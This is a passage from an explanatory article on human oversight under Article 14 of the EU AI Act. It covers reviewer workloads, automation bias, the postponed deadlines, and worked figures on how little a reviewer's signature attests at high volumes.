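- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

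The article doesn't set a minimum detection rate, a minimum time per item or a maximum number of items per reviewer. A provider could build a system that enables all five things, and an employer could then give each reviewer 2,000 outputs a day. Whether that still counts as effective oversight is debatable. Employers have duties of their own, including assigning competent people, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains, but even a competent reviewer would have only 14.4 seconds per item in an eight-hour day.

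The AI Act's passage on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is probably a weak remedy, because the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output in research Green cites. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and describes challenges in enforcing the awareness requirement. An inspector could check that a manual mentions automation bias, but would need an experiment or an audit to tell whether reviewers had overcome it.

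Technical standards may eventually make the requirements more specific. In May 2026, Data Protection Report wrote that three of the planned European standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were available as drafts, while most of the others were still in preparation.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. The rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment, education and essential services now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An ordinary coding assistant would usually fall outside both groups.

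Green found that under older laws banning solely automated decisions, adding a person to the process can exempt a system from the ban. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 avoid this weakness. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement has no effect on whether the guidelines class a system as high-risk, so a company couldn't escape the requirements by adding a sign-off.

### What a signature can attest

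A signature on an AI output adds assurance only to the extent that approved outputs are less likely to be wrong than unreviewed ones. If 1% of 2,000 items contain errors and the reviewer catches 15% of those errors, approval lowers an item's chance of being wrong from 1% to about 0.85%. The signature therefore adds little, even though it seems to mean that the output is correct. Customers would be just as well protected without a reviewer if the AI system's error rate fell to about 0.85%.

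The signature means more in the filtered queue, where it lowers the chance of an error from 16% to about 4.5% (4 errors among the 88 approved items). But a signed item is still over 20 times as likely to be wrong as one of the 1,900 unreviewed items, only 0.2% of which contain errors. Anyone who treated the signature as a mark of quality would therefore put more trust in the items that are more likely to be wrong.

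The time available limits what a reviewer can honestly confirm.

| Time per item | Items in eight hours | The most a signature can attest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s, as reported at Cigna | 24,000 | An authorised person released the item |
| 14.4 s | 2,000 | The reviewer read a short description and saw nothing obviously wrong |
| 4.8 min | 100 | The reviewer compared the item with the original request and checked for a few specific problems |
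| 27 min | 17 | The reviewer checked nine figures against their sources |

These are upper limits, because a person can spend time on an item without checking it. They also depend on the kind of work.

At 2,000 items a day, a manager who signs one statement about the whole process could vouch for more than a reviewer who signs every item. The statement might say that auditors, who catch about 80% of errors, rechecked 748 randomly chosen approvals from the past month and found no errors, so fewer than 0.5% of that month's approvals contained errors, with 95% confidence. It would name the version of the AI system and the kinds of work it covered. It wouldn't show that any particular item was correct, and someone harmed by one would still need a way to have a person review their case properly. But the manager signing it would have the power to change the volume, the staffing or the AI system,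 which a reviewer approving an item every 14 seconds usually doesn't have.
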